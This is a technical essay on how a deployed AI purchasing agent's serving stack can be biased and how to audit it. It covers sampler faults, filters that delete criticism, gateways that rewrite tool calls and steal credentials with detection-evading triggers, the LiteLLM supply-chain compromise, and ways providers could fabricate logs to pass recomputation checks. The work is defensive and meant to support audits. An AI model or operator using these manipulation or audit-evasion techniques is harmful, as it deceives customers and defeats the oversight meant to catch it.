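The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers that used TPUs, Google's AI chips. An optimization for speed occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who wrote in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

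The third fault goes back to an earlier problem, which Anthropic noticed in December 2024 and worked around. Claude's probabilities are spread over many chips, and the sampler has to find the most probable tokens among them. The model computed probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler (the program that translates source code into instructions for the chips) converted some of the calculations to 32 bits. Different steps could then rank different tokens highest, and the most probable token sometimes disappeared.

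In August 2025, engineers rewrote the sampling code to remove the cause and took out the workaround, not knowing that the workaround had also been hiding a deeper compiler bug. To save time, the code used an approximate version of top-k, which was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable tokens. But it returned completely wrong results for certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching debugging tools on or off could make the fault appear or disappear. Anthropic replaced the approximate version with an exact one and accepted a small loss of speed.

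The company had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, checked some answers by hand, and released changes to small groups first. These measures missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The small share of affected requests also made the problem harder to detect. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, about eight questions in a 1,000-question test would go to the wrong servers, and even if the model failed all eight, its score would drop by only 0.8 points.

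Users' complaints were hard to interpret because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic has since promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous tests on the live system, and better tools for investigating complaints.

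### From accident to intent

The bugs are good evidence that serving code can change a leading company's product for some users, for weeks, without the company's tests catching it. An auditor who compared only the source code with the approved version would have missed the approximate top-k fault, because it arose when the code was compiled. Checking a hash of the compiled program covers more, but the hash would still match if the company had approved the program with the bug in it.

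It is much harder to infer how long a deliberate change would last. People complain about Thai characters in an English answer but not about a fluent recommendation of C, so tampering could last longer than these bugs did. However, an insider has to put the preference somewhere, and a reviewer can recognize a line of code that names a supplier, or a list of 40 hospitals, far more easily than an unexpected interaction with a compiler. The post also provides no evidence of how often anyone tampers with sampling code.

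An operator caught favouring C could blame a bug, sometimes truthfully. If a faulty top-k drops the most probable supplier, C's share rises from 10% to 25% without anyone intending it. But the same fault would also help unlikely choices in other subjects, so an investigator could check orders for syringes, bed linen and software. A bug is plausible if less likely suppliers gained there too, but a gain for C alone would need another explanation.

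## Output filters, rewriting and gateways

After the sampler picks the last token, the answer passes through more code, written as g in the formula, before the hospital's clerk sees it. The model's provider usually runs part of g, the company that built the purchasing agent may run another part, and a gateway between the two can also change the answer. A biased g can favour supplier C even if the model, its context and its sampler all work as approved.

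### What can happen to a finished answer

| Action | Ordinary use | Use in favour of C |
|---|---|---|
| Block the answer | Withhold dangerous instructions | Refuse questions about C's safety record |
| Redact part of it | Remove a patient's name | Remove C's delivery charge |
| Replace part of it | Correct a date format | Put C's name in an order meant for A |
| Ask the model again | Retry when the output has the wrong format | Retry when the answer recommends A or B |
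| Have a second model rewrite it | Shorten or simplify the text | Soften criticism of C |

Asking the model again works like secretly choosing among several drafts. Retrying once whenever an answer recommends A or B would raise C's share of recommendations from 10% to 19%.

An edit can also affect an agent's later rounds if the scaffold stores the edited version in the conversation, because the model then reads it as its own words. For example, if the model warns in the second round that C's gloves tear easily and a filter deletes the warning, the context contains no sign of it when the agent places the order in the fifth round.

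### Bias by omission

A filter can slant an answer just by deleting sentences. Suppose the agent writes ten sentences about each supplier, and the filter deletes five of the six that criticize supplier C.

| Supplier | Favourable sentences | Critical sentences, before and after | Favourable share, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 3 → 3 | 70% → 70% |
| B | 6 | 4 → 4 | 60% → 60% |
| C | 4 | 6 → 1 | 40% → 80% |

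C moves from last place to first. The model wrote every sentence that remains, and all of them may be true, so a clerk who checks them one by one will find nothing wrong. If f is the favourable share before filtering and r is the fraction of critical sentences that the filter deletes, the new share is

f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − r))

Deleting only half of the criticism would still raise C's share from 40% to 57%.

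The operator could defend such a filter as protection against defamation claims, which some companies may well want, but a filter built for that purpose should let through about as much criticism of A as of C. An auditor can test this by writing twenty critical sentences, once with A's name and once with C's, and asking the agent to repeat each one word for word. The filter in the example would pass all twenty sentences about A and roughly three of those about C. As with other selective tampering, the auditor has to run the test from an affected hospital's account.

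### A legitimate reason to rewrite

Providers sometimes have good reasons to change a model's text and keep their methods secret. One is to stop competitors from copying the model by distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". The teacher's written reasoning is especially useful for this because it shows the student how to reach an answer.

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, had a second model rewrite the teacher's reasoning before delivery. They wanted rewrites that meet two conditions:

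Acc(S) − Acc(S′) > δ

Acc(T) − Acc(T′) ≤ ε

Acc is accuracy, S is a student trained on the original text, and S′ is one trained on the rewritten text. T and T′ are the teacher's answers before and after rewriting. Rewriting should lower the student's accuracy a lot (by more than δ) and the teacher's very little (by at most ε). The researchers had a language model propose instructions for the rewriter, then scored each one by how much it harmed small stand-in students.

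The best rewrites cut student models' accuracy by up to 61.3%, while the teacher's accuracy held steady or improved. Stronger students lost more than weaker ones. The same technique can plant a watermark, an unusual association between a trigger and a target word that students learn from the text. The provider can then query a suspected copy to check for the association.

A copier who knew what the rewriter does could try to undo it, so Ma and colleagues require the changes to be hard to notice. A customer who discovers that the delivered reasoning differs from what the model wrote therefore can't conclude that somebody is serving a hidden interest. The provider could still announce, without giving details, that it rewrites reasoning to prevent copying and never changes the final answer. An auditor could check that the final answer stays the same, most easily in mathematics, where an answer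 is right or wrong. In a supplier comparison, however, a rewriter could leave A as the cheapest option and still make the case for C sound better.

Watermarking also suggests a possible exception to the earlier point that a change to the serving stack does not reproduce itself. The trigger and target can in principle be anything, so a rewriter might be able to associate C with reliability in text that other companies use for training. The experiments tested watermarks rather than commercial preferences, so it is unclear how well this would work.

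### Why a gateway can read and change everything

According to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), developers use gateways to reach several models through a single address, manage access keys, reduce costs, and switch to another model when one fails. Most agents can connect to a gateway. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter. Of the 25 for which a custom address made sense, 23 accepted one or the user's own key.

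Encryption does not protect the hospital from its gateway. TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, protects data between the two ends of a connection, and the agent's connection ends at the gateway. The gateway decrypts the request, chooses a provider account, and sends the request to the provider over a second encrypted connection. The answer comes back the same way. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that the gateway therefore has the prompt, the answer and every tool input and output in plain text, and that the agent can't tell whether it received the provider's exact response. The hospital agreed to let the gateway read its traffic, but anyone who can read and forward messages there can also change them.

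A gateway can add a sentence to the context, substitute another model, or falsify a tool result before the model reads it. It can also alter a tool call after the model writes it. Altering the call is the most direct route, because the agent carries out any call in a valid format. If the model writes an order to supplier A and the gateway changes the supplier field to C, the agent orders from C. In one of Luo and colleagues' benchmarks, changing a single field this way misdirected agents on 89.1% of tasks.

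According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, a request can pass through several gateways before it reaches a provider, and the customer normally configures and sees only the first.

### Gateways caught altering tool calls

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested gateways, which they call routers. They bought access to 28 paid gateways from sellers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public online communities. They checked the tool calls the gateways returned for malicious code, and planted monitored credentials in the traffic to see whether anyone would use them.

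One paid and eight free gateways injected malicious code. Seventeen touched the planted Amazon cloud credentials, and one used a planted private key to take cryptocurrency. Two used triggers to avoid detection. Help Net Security reports that in one case the changes began only after 50 requests, and in another they affected only sessions where the agent ran commands without asking its user. A short test with a person approving each command would have missed both.

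Gateways with honest owners can also expose their customers. Liu and colleagues set up weakly protected gateways, which strangers found and built into their own services. About two billion tokens passed through the gateways. The traffic included 440 Codex sessions, 401 of them running without approval, and exposed 99 credentials. People using those services may not have chosen the gateway that handled their data.

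These figures don't measure how common malicious gateways are. The sample came from resale markets and free lists, where risks are probably higher than among established companies. The paid group had only 28 gateways, and even if they had been chosen at random, one malicious case would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 18%. The researchers may also have missed some malicious gateways, because they could count only those whose triggers their tests happened to set off. They were looking for malicious code and theft, so a gateway that favoured one supplier could have passed.

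*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found much less injected content than the earlier study, with no confirmed cases in 3,332 answers to harmless coding and set-up requests. It tested 20 gateways that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both in October 2026. If the answers are independent, the true rate for such requests is probably below 0.09%. But these gateways had English websites and accepted credit cards or PayPal, and the requests involved no secrets, long conversations or commands that an agent would run. The tests would therefore have missed a gateway that injects content only during unattended sessions. Because of these limits, Wu and colleagues warn against combining their rates with those of the earlier study.

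They did find other discrepancies. Four gateways returned a total of 30 tool calls, 24 of them from one gateway, although tools were switched off in the request. The calls named a harmless dummy tool, and none appeared when the researchers repeated the test. Another gateway refused 29 of 135 harmless requests to Claude Opus 5, compared with one refusal from the official service. With refusals excluded, the gateway's accuracy did not differ detectably from the official model's. An added filter or hidden instruction would fit this pattern, but the study could not establish the cause.

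Five gateways reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. A hidden system prompt or false accounting could explain the extra tokens. The researchers could check billing at only one of the five gateways, which charged for the extra tokens.

### The LiteLLM compromise

An attacker who compromises widely used gateway software can reach many operators at once. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that companies can run on their own servers. On 24 March 2026, someone uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public registry most Python programmers use to install software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), both versions contained malicious code in the gateway's main server file.

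The code searched for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. The company does not mention altered answers in its account. But code in that file runs in the program that handles every request and response, so an attacker with the same access could have edited either.

*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), written by the people who run LiteLLM, traces the compromise to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran automatically when it built new releases. LiteLLM had not pinned the scanner to a specific version, so its build system ran a compromised copy. All the build steps shared one environment, which also held the long-lived passwords for publishing releases. With these, the attacker could upload packages directly to PyPI without changing LiteLLM's public source code. Anyone who reviewed that code would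 have found nothing wrong, because the published package no longer matched it. Help Net Security attributes the compromise to dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches an attacker's package in place of the intended one, but the accounts from LiteLLM and PyPI both point to Trivy and are closer to the evidence.

LiteLLM says the malicious packages were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI runs the registry and received its first report 79 minutes after the upload. Users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. FutureSearch, which first reported the problem to PyPI, adds in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the owner's account closed a public warning on GitHub and that hundreds of bots flooded the warning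 with spam. Customers therefore couldn't rely on the project's own page to warn them.

Fixing the version in advance protected people. LiteLLM's official ready-made server image was unaffected because it listed exact versions of its components. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version. PyPI recommends using lock files, which record a hash of each package, and waiting a few days before installing new releases. LiteLLM has since begun signing its server images, which helps only if an attacker cannot steal the signing key along with the publishing passwords.

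### Rules on the customer's side

A customer can check tool calls before carrying them out. Liu and colleagues tested a policy gate that blocks any call its rules don't allow, a detector for unusual responses, and a log that nobody can edit afterwards. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, a blog post on the study, reports that the gate blocked every injected call in the basic test and 1.0% of harmless ones. But an attacker who knew the rules got past the gate every time. The detector flagged 89.0% of plain injections and about half of those designed to evade it.

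The hospital's rules might require a person to approve any order above $5,000 or from a new supplier. This would limit the damage from a hijacked agent whatever the cause, including a poisoned tool description. It would not catch a gateway that changes supplier A to supplier C in a $900 order if the hospital already buys from both, because the agent could legitimately have placed the altered order. The log would show supplier C, since it records the order that arrived. The hospital needs evidence of what the model wrote to detect the change.

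### Responses signed by the provider

A provider can supply that evidence by signing each response before it reaches the gateway. Liu and colleagues found that no provider enforced such a check. Luo and colleagues built one called sign-c. A program on the provider's side signs the model's tool calls, and a small program beside the agent verifies the signature before the agent acts. It signs

b = (s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c)))

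Here s identifies the session, t identifies the turn, q is the request, c is the part of the response that the agent will carry out, and H is a hash function. The session, turn and request together prevent a gateway from reusing an order signed on another occasion.

The function κ converts a message to a standard form, because honest gateways often rearrange fields, change spacing or reassemble an answer that arrived in pieces. If the provider signed the exact bytes of the response, these harmless changes would invalidate the signature. For a response, κ keeps only the name, identifier and arguments of each tool call, the order of the calls, and the reason the model stopped. Changing the supplier field from A to C therefore changes κ's output, but adding a space between fields does not.

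A gateway might also remove the signature and claim that the provider doesn't sign its responses. The program beside the agent must therefore already have a record of which providers sign and their public keys. It can get this information directly from the provider, or its developer can include it in the installation package. The gateway can still block a response, but the customer will notice. In tests on a popular open-source gateway, sign-c rejected every altered response and no genuine ones, and added 0.0167% to the response time.

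The signature doesn't cover ordinary prose, so a gateway could delete the criticism of C from a written comparison without invalidating the signature on any accompanying tool call. Luo and colleagues concentrate on tool calls because these determine what an agent does, but the clerk may choose a supplier after reading the comparison. Providers could extend the method to prose if they agreed on a standard form that legitimate reformatting wouldn't change. The signature also doesn't cover reported token counts, and Wu and colleagues add that signing a count would not prove that the provider measured it correctly.

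A gateway can't change a signed order undetected because it doesn't have the private key. The provider has the key and can sign anything. If the provider's filter changes A to C before the signing program runs, the hospital receives an order for C with a valid signature. The threat model for sign-c assumes an honest provider.

Running the signing program immediately after the sampler, with a separate team controlling the key, can help against a dishonest employee. An employee who can edit only the filter will then break the signature by changing the order. Legitimate redactions will also break it, so the provider would need to sign a second record for those, containing hashes of the original and edited text and the version of the filter that made the change. A dishonest provider could still falsify both records.

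### Comparing the raw output with the delivered text

The most direct test for a biased filter is to compare what the model wrote with what the customer received. The provider has to save the raw output before any filter runs, and the delivered copy should come from the customer, since a gateway may have changed the text after it left the provider. If the filter only deletes text, ordinary software can list the missing sentences. In the glove example, the list would contain five criticisms of C and none of A or B.

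Rewriting is harder to check because almost every sentence may differ, so the auditor has to compare the content, such as which supplier each version recommends and which drawbacks it mentions. Comparing both versions is still far more sensitive than counting recommendations in delivered answers, which takes about 29,000 queries to reveal a rise in supplier C's share of recommendations from 10% to 10.5%. To produce that rise, a rewriter must change the recommendation in at least 0.5% of answers, so 1,000 pairs would contain about five changed recommendations for the auditor to read. If these changes were mistakes, as likely to hurt C as to help it, all five would favour C only about 3% of the time.

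The raw text can include private data or dangerous instructions that the filter removed for good reason, so the provider can't send it to every customer. The provider could instead let an independent auditor compare the raw and delivered text on the provider's premises and publish how many edits each filter made, by subject and by company affected. The auditor could check the delivered text against customers' copies, but would have no such check on the raw text. Only the provider sees it, and the provider could hide an edit by saving the edited answer as the raw output.

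## Recomputing logged answers to check the serving code

If a provider saves an edited answer as the raw output, an auditor can detect this by rerunning the audited weights on the same input, because the audited model would probably not have written that answer. This tests all the code between the context and the raw output without requiring the auditor to read it. The check also works on customers' ordinary answers, so the provider can't recognize the audit.

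### From the log to a comparison

For each answer, the provider logs the full context as tokens, the hash of the weights, the sampler's settings, the random seed and the output. The seed is the starting number for the sampler's random number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. The provider publishes a hash of the log before the auditor draws a random sample of answers.

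An independent machine runs the audited weights on each sampled context together with its logged answer, computing the model's scores for every possible token at every position in a single pass. Models often process text this way three to five times as fast as they generate it, according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025). The machine then uses the logged settings and seed to work out which token the sampler should have picked at each position, and compares it with the logged token.

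Most modern serving programs pick tokens by a method called Gumbel-max. They use the seed to draw a random number g_i for each token i, and pick the token with the highest total

z_i + T × g_i

where z_i is the token's score and T is the temperature. In the glove example, the scores of suppliers A, B and C can be the logarithms of their probabilities, which are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. Suppose the seed gives the random numbers 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1. At T = 1 the totals are −0.31, −0.70 and −1.20, so the sampler should pick A. A sampler that secretly adds 2 to C's score gets a total of 0.80 for C and picks C instead. The auditor sees C in the log where the seed requires A, with a gap of 0.89 between their correct totals.

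Without the seed, this answer would prove almost nothing, because the model recommends C 10% of the time anyway.

| Tampering | Result of recomputing the logged answer |
|---|---|
| Swapped model | The scores differ, so some tokens don't match |
| Biased sampler | Mismatch wherever the bias changed the choice |
| Steering vector | The scores differ, so some tokens don't match |
| Answer rewritten before logging | Mismatch where the rewriting begins, and probably later |
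| Answer rewritten after logging | Match, but the customer's copy differs from the log |
| Secret choice among several drafts | Match, if the provider can choose its own seeds |
| Hidden instruction missing from the logged context | The scores differ, so some tokens don't match |
| Hidden instruction or poisoned document in the logged context | Match |

The row on steering is an inference, because the experiments described below didn't test steering. The inference is based on the fact that a steering vector can change an answer only by changing the scores, which the auditor's machine computes without the vector.

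To stop the provider from secretly choosing among drafts, someone else has to determine the seed. *Sable* (2026) computes it as a hash of a random number from the client, the prompt, the decoding settings and a commitment to the weights (a published value that fixes them without revealing them). Each request then has only one valid answer. A provider that writes part of the context could still change an unimportant word to get a new seed, so the auditor should also look for unexplained variation in that text.

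### Why honest machines disagree

A second run often gives a slightly different result even without tampering. Computers store a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. Thinking Machines Lab's 2025 post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example. Adding 10^20 to 0.1 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, but subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

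Servers usually process several customers' requests together in a batch. The batch size affects how the chip splits up its sums, and so how it rounds them. To a customer, the batch size is random because it depends on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab considers this variation the main reason that services give varying answers even at a temperature of zero, where the sampler always takes the most probable token. At that temperature, the lab asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

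Results also differ between chips. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that serving software picks different multiplication routines for different generations of graphics chip, and that these routines add numbers in different orders.

Rounding changes a token only when two candidates are nearly tied, but one changed token can alter everything after it. The auditor therefore runs the model on the logged answer instead of generating a new one, so that a near-tie causes one mismatch and doesn't affect the comparison of later tokens.

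### Making the arithmetic repeatable

One solution is to make the order of additions independent of the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant routines, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman came out identical. The new routines slowed the server. In a separate test with the smaller Qwen3-8B, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds normally, 55 with the first version of the new routines and 42 with an improved version.

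Two popular open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now offer modes of this kind. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for repeatable output could force the whole batch through the slower routines and cut its throughput by 56%. The later *CoRun* (2026) reduces this slowdown by keeping the faster routines and controlling the shape of the batches they process. It reports 15–324% higher throughput than batch-invariant serving on three large models.

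These modes don't always produce identical numbers. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of each mode on two small models. One test is especially relevant to audits because it compares the scores a model computes while writing with those it computes while reading the same text. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four versions passed all 384 comparisons and the fourth passed three. On Gemma 3 4B, each passed between 3 and 192. Qin and colleagues then built a serving program with a mathematical proof that its results don't depend on batching or on how it stores earlier work. It passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It was faster than vLLM's repeatable mode but slower than SGLang's, and slower than both programs' normal modes.

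A repeatable server can still give biased answers, for example by always adding 2 to C's score. Repeatability only makes the bias easier to detect when another machine recomputes the answer without the added 2.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that providers don't need slower routines, because an auditor can reproduce an ordinary server's rounding exactly by using the same type of chip, software versions, number format, division of work across chips and batch size. Of these, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the provider has to log one extra whole number per pass through the model. In Cankaya's tests with unmodified software, results under matching conditions were identical to the last bit, except for some models with weights compressed to whole numbers, where one routine added numbers in a random order.

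Because the auditor matches the provider's software so closely, both machines could run the same altered or faulty program and produce the same wrong answer. The auditor should therefore compile the program from reviewed source code, although a compiler bug like the one behind Anthropic's top-k fault could still affect both copies. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA chips, so an auditor can check the result with largely separate code. He validated it on a complete pass through Qwen 3 4B, a small model.

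### Allowing for small differences

An auditor who can't match the provider's set-up exactly has to decide how much difference to accept. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's internal values instead of its words. For every 32 tokens, the provider logs a compact fingerprint of the 128 largest values in the model's last layer, chosen because rounding affects large values least. The auditor recomputes these values and accepts the answer if at most 38 of them differ in rough size and the remaining digits are close enough. On a model with 13 billion parameters, making the fingerprints took 0.26 milliseconds per token, and checking them took 81 milliseconds.

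Ong and colleagues also tested system prompts hidden from the auditor. One told the model to advertise a vitamin supplement when users asked about health, another to avoid discussing homelessness and poverty, and a third to praise tacos. At least 67 of the 128 values differed each time, compared with at most 28 in honest runs on different chips and software. TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, but the researchers had set its thresholds after looking at some of the same data. They expect small changes to a prompt, or slight fine-tuning, to be much harder to detect.

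Fingerprints cannot show who wrote an answer. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider could write any text, run the audited model over it, and log the resulting fingerprints, which would all be valid. An edit that changes A to C would therefore pass the check.

Their own main method, Token-DiFR, also checks the sampler. It needs only the tokens and the seed, so it adds no work for the provider. The auditor computes the gap between the correct token's total and the logged token's total, as in the glove example, and averages it over many tokens. In their experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, giving a gap of zero. A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed internal values and has the same weakness as TOPLOC.

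The table gives some accuracies as AUC, the probability that a batch of altered output gets a more suspicious score than a batch of honest output.

| Method | Extra data in the log | Models tested | Published accuracy | Checks the sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, INTELLECT-1, Gemma 2 9B | No errors on swapped models, hidden prompts or reduced number precision | No |
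| Token-DiFR | The seed | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-30B | AUC above 0.999 for a 4-bit copy after 300 tokens | Yes |
| Activation-DiFR | 25–75% less than TOPLOC for the same accuracy | The same three as Token-DiFR | AUC above 0.999 for a 4-bit copy after 2 tokens | No |

Token-DiFR has trouble detecting small changes when the auditor has to accept several types of chip. On Qwen3-30B, it could not reliably tell a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 even with 10,000 tokens. It also missed a simulated bug in which the sampler ignored the scores 1% of the time and chose one of the top two tokens at random. A version that used only rare, large gaps detected the bug with 10,000 tokens. With matching hardware, the standard version detected even the smallest changes within a few thousand tokens.

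These tolerances make a single altered glove order hard to prove. In the published data for Llama 3.1 8B, roughly one honest token in 1,000 had a gap larger than 0.89, so many honest answers of 500 tokens would contain such a token. The auditor should therefore examine the mismatches at supplier names. Rounding would favour A as often as C, so it would not explain a long series of mismatches in favour of C.

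Repeating the recomputation doesn't always make up for a loose acceptance threshold. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) studied AI workflows whose results vary between runs, with attackers who tailored their fabrications to the threshold. More repetitions measured a fabrication's distance from honest results more precisely but didn't increase that distance, so a fabrication within the threshold still passed.

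Both DiFR methods require the weights, so only the developer or an auditor with access can use them on closed models. For open models, customers can already run a limited check by setting the temperature to zero, because the seed then doesn't matter. Karvonen and colleagues ran this check on five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B. Three differed noticeably from the reference, two of them probably partly because they used an older chat format and system prompt. But a dishonest provider could pass the check by serving the genuine model only when the temperature is zero.

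### Proving the calculation

A cryptographic proof of inference lets an auditor check an answer without recomputing it. The provider commits to its weights and produces a proof that running the model with those weights on the logged context gives the logged output. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the auditor doesn't see the weights. *Sable*'s proof also covers token sampling.

The obstacle is the time it takes to generate a proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a proof system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove a run of Llama 2 7B and 2.4 seconds to verify it. For the 13-billion-parameter version, Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of 18 days to prove an answer of 2,000 tokens, plus 23 days to prepare the commitments. That estimate assumes a separate proof for every token. *Sable* instead proves one pass over the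 finished text, just as an auditor's machine processes a whole answer at once.

Newer systems are faster. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) is mainly about proving how a developer trained a model, but it also reports that proving a pass over 512 tokens took 15.7 seconds for a model with 0.125 billion parameters and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. Proving every answer would be far too slow, but proving 500 random answers of this length from the larger model would take about 18 hours, which would be feasible for an audit. *IMMACULATE* (2026) combines random audits with proofs in this way. Proofs for the largest current models would take longer, and *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of governance mechanisms, still classifies proofs of inference as requiring research and development.

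Some systems save time by proving only part of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a protocol in which the provider commits to all intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds but reveals only those along a sampled path through the network. Each check takes 12.4 milliseconds and covers a small part of the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves randomly chosen sections of models with up to 70 billion parameters. It warns that the proof covers a replay in the proof system's own arithmetic and is not evidence that the original run took place.

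### How many answers to recompute

Suppose someone has altered 1% of the answers in a log, and that the auditor's check is perfect. If the auditor recomputes 500 random answers, the chance of catching at least one altered answer is

1 − 0.99^500 = 99.3%

This depends on the number of answers sampled and hardly at all on the size of the log, so 500 answers are enough whether the log covers a thousand hospitals or a million.

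In the glove example, suppose a biased sampler at 40 of 2,000 hospitals raises C's share from 10% to 60%. It acts on 2% of all glove orders and changes the supplier in half of those, so it alters 1% of glove orders. An auditor who recomputes 500 random glove orders will almost certainly catch an altered one. But only 5% of the traffic concerns gloves, so if the auditor samples 500 answers from all requests, just 0.05% of which are altered, the chance falls to 22%. A 95% chance would then require about 6,000 answers, still far fewer than the millions needed when counting recommendations.

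The calculation assumes that one mismatch proves tampering, which is true only if honest machines produce identical results. If the method tolerates some differences, the auditor needs enough altered answers to show a pattern.

### Fixing the log before the sample

If the provider knows which answers the auditor will check, it can be dishonest about the rest. It must therefore commit to every entry before the sample is chosen, and nobody should be able to predict the sample. In *IMMACULATE*, the provider returns a commitment to the model's scores with each answer, so the customer already has it when an audit begins. Logging the scores takes about 1 kilobyte per token, even for the largest open models.

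A provider could also leave altered answers out of the log. Customers' receipts protect against this too, because a hospital can check that every answer it received appears in the log with the same text. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests another approach, in which a developer would prove that its recorded workloads account for the total capacity of its data centres. This might reveal a large unrecorded workload, but not a few missing glove orders.

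A complete log can still describe a run that never happened. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness, where the declared computation produces the declared result, from uniqueness, where nobody could feasibly have made the declaration without running that computation. Recomputation tests only faithfulness. For example, a provider that used a hidden instruction to favour a particular answer could search for an innocent-looking context and seed that produce the same answer, and log those instead. This becomes much harder if the client supplies part of the seed and keeps a copy of its own request.

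The log also has to record any shortcuts that affect sampling. In speculative decoding, a small model proposes tokens and a larger one accepts or rejects them. Karvonen and colleagues outline how an auditor could replay this process if the server records what happened to each token, but they haven't tested it.

### Reviewing the context and protecting users

Recomputing an answer won't reveal a false note in the hospital's memory, a poisoned price list or a hidden instruction if it is in the logged context, because the model did produce that answer from that input. It also won't reveal a loyalty in the weights, because the auditor's machine uses the same weights. Someone therefore has to review the context separately, by comparing fixed prompts with their approved versions and tracing documents and tool results to their sources.

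The contexts may contain patients' names, contracts or passwords, which limits who can read them. But a program can do the recomputation on the provider's premises and report only the mismatches, so no person has to read the logged text. The program doesn't need the text of other customers' requests, because Cankaya found that the number of requests in a batch could affect a result but their contents did not. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes that clients run the recomputation inside trusted hardware, which would let them check a proprietary model without seeing its weights.

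Reviewing the context is harder to automate, since a reviewer may need to know the hospital's affairs to recognize a false claim about its preferred supplier. The hospital can review its own requests and the documents its agent retrieved, but the provider may want to keep its system prompt confidential. An independent auditor could then read the system prompt while the hospital reads the rest, and a hash of each part would show that both belong to the same logged context. The provider also has to delete the text eventually. *IMMACULATE* lets it do so after a set period if the customer hasn't asked for an audit, so if a hospital discovers a suspicious contract a year later, it may be too late to recompute the advice behind it.

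## Attesting the running configuration, and who holds the keys

Recomputation checks an answer after the hospital has received it, and by then the agent may already have placed the order. The hospital would be better protected if it could refuse to send a request until the operator's machine had shown which software it was running. This requires a list of everything that should be running, and evidence from the machine that what is running matches the list.

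### The configuration manifest

A configuration manifest is a signed list of the hashes and settings of every part of a deployed system. The purchasing agent's manifest would have at least eight entries.

| Entry | What it records | Example of a change it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hash of every weight file, including adapters, compressed copies and the embedding model | A copy fine-tuned to favour C |
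| System prompt | Hash of the template and the rules for filling in its blanks | An added sentence about C |
| Scaffold code | Hash of the compiled program and its libraries | A compaction routine that drops cheap quotes |
| Router policy | The available models and the rule for choosing among them | A special rule for 40 hospitals |
| Sampler settings | Temperature, top-k, top-p, token biases, and how the system chooses among drafts | A bias towards C's name |
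| Filters | Hash of every rule and of any model that rewrites answers | A rule that deletes criticism of C |
| Tool definitions | Hash of each description, and the address and public key of each tool's server | A description altered after approval |
| Corpus snapshot | Merkle root of the documents and vectors, and the ranking rules | A higher score for C's brochure |

The operator hashes the entries together to get one value for the whole configuration:

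m = H(h_1, h_2, ..., h_8)

Changing any entry changes m. The operator signs m together with a version number and an expiry date, so that nobody can bring back an old version with a known flaw. If every answer comes with m, hospitals can compare their whole configurations as easily as they compare the roots of their document collections.

If the operator releases new versions gradually, the manifest must list every version and the rule that assigns customers to them. An easily checked rule is to hash each account number with a published random number and pick the accounts with the lowest 5% of results. Even an operator who chose the random number could not make this rule select 40 particular hospitals.

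Publishing m does not reveal a confidential system prompt. Publishing the separate hashes is riskier for short or predictable entries, such as the temperature, because anyone could hash every plausible value and see which one matches. The operator can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each entry before hashing it and giving those numbers only to auditors.

Notes in memory, tool results and web pages don't exist when the operator signs the manifest, so the manifest can only specify the code that handles them. The program must also refuse to load any prompt, filter or setting that the manifest doesn't list. Otherwise an operator could publish an accurate manifest and still load the glove rule as an extra.

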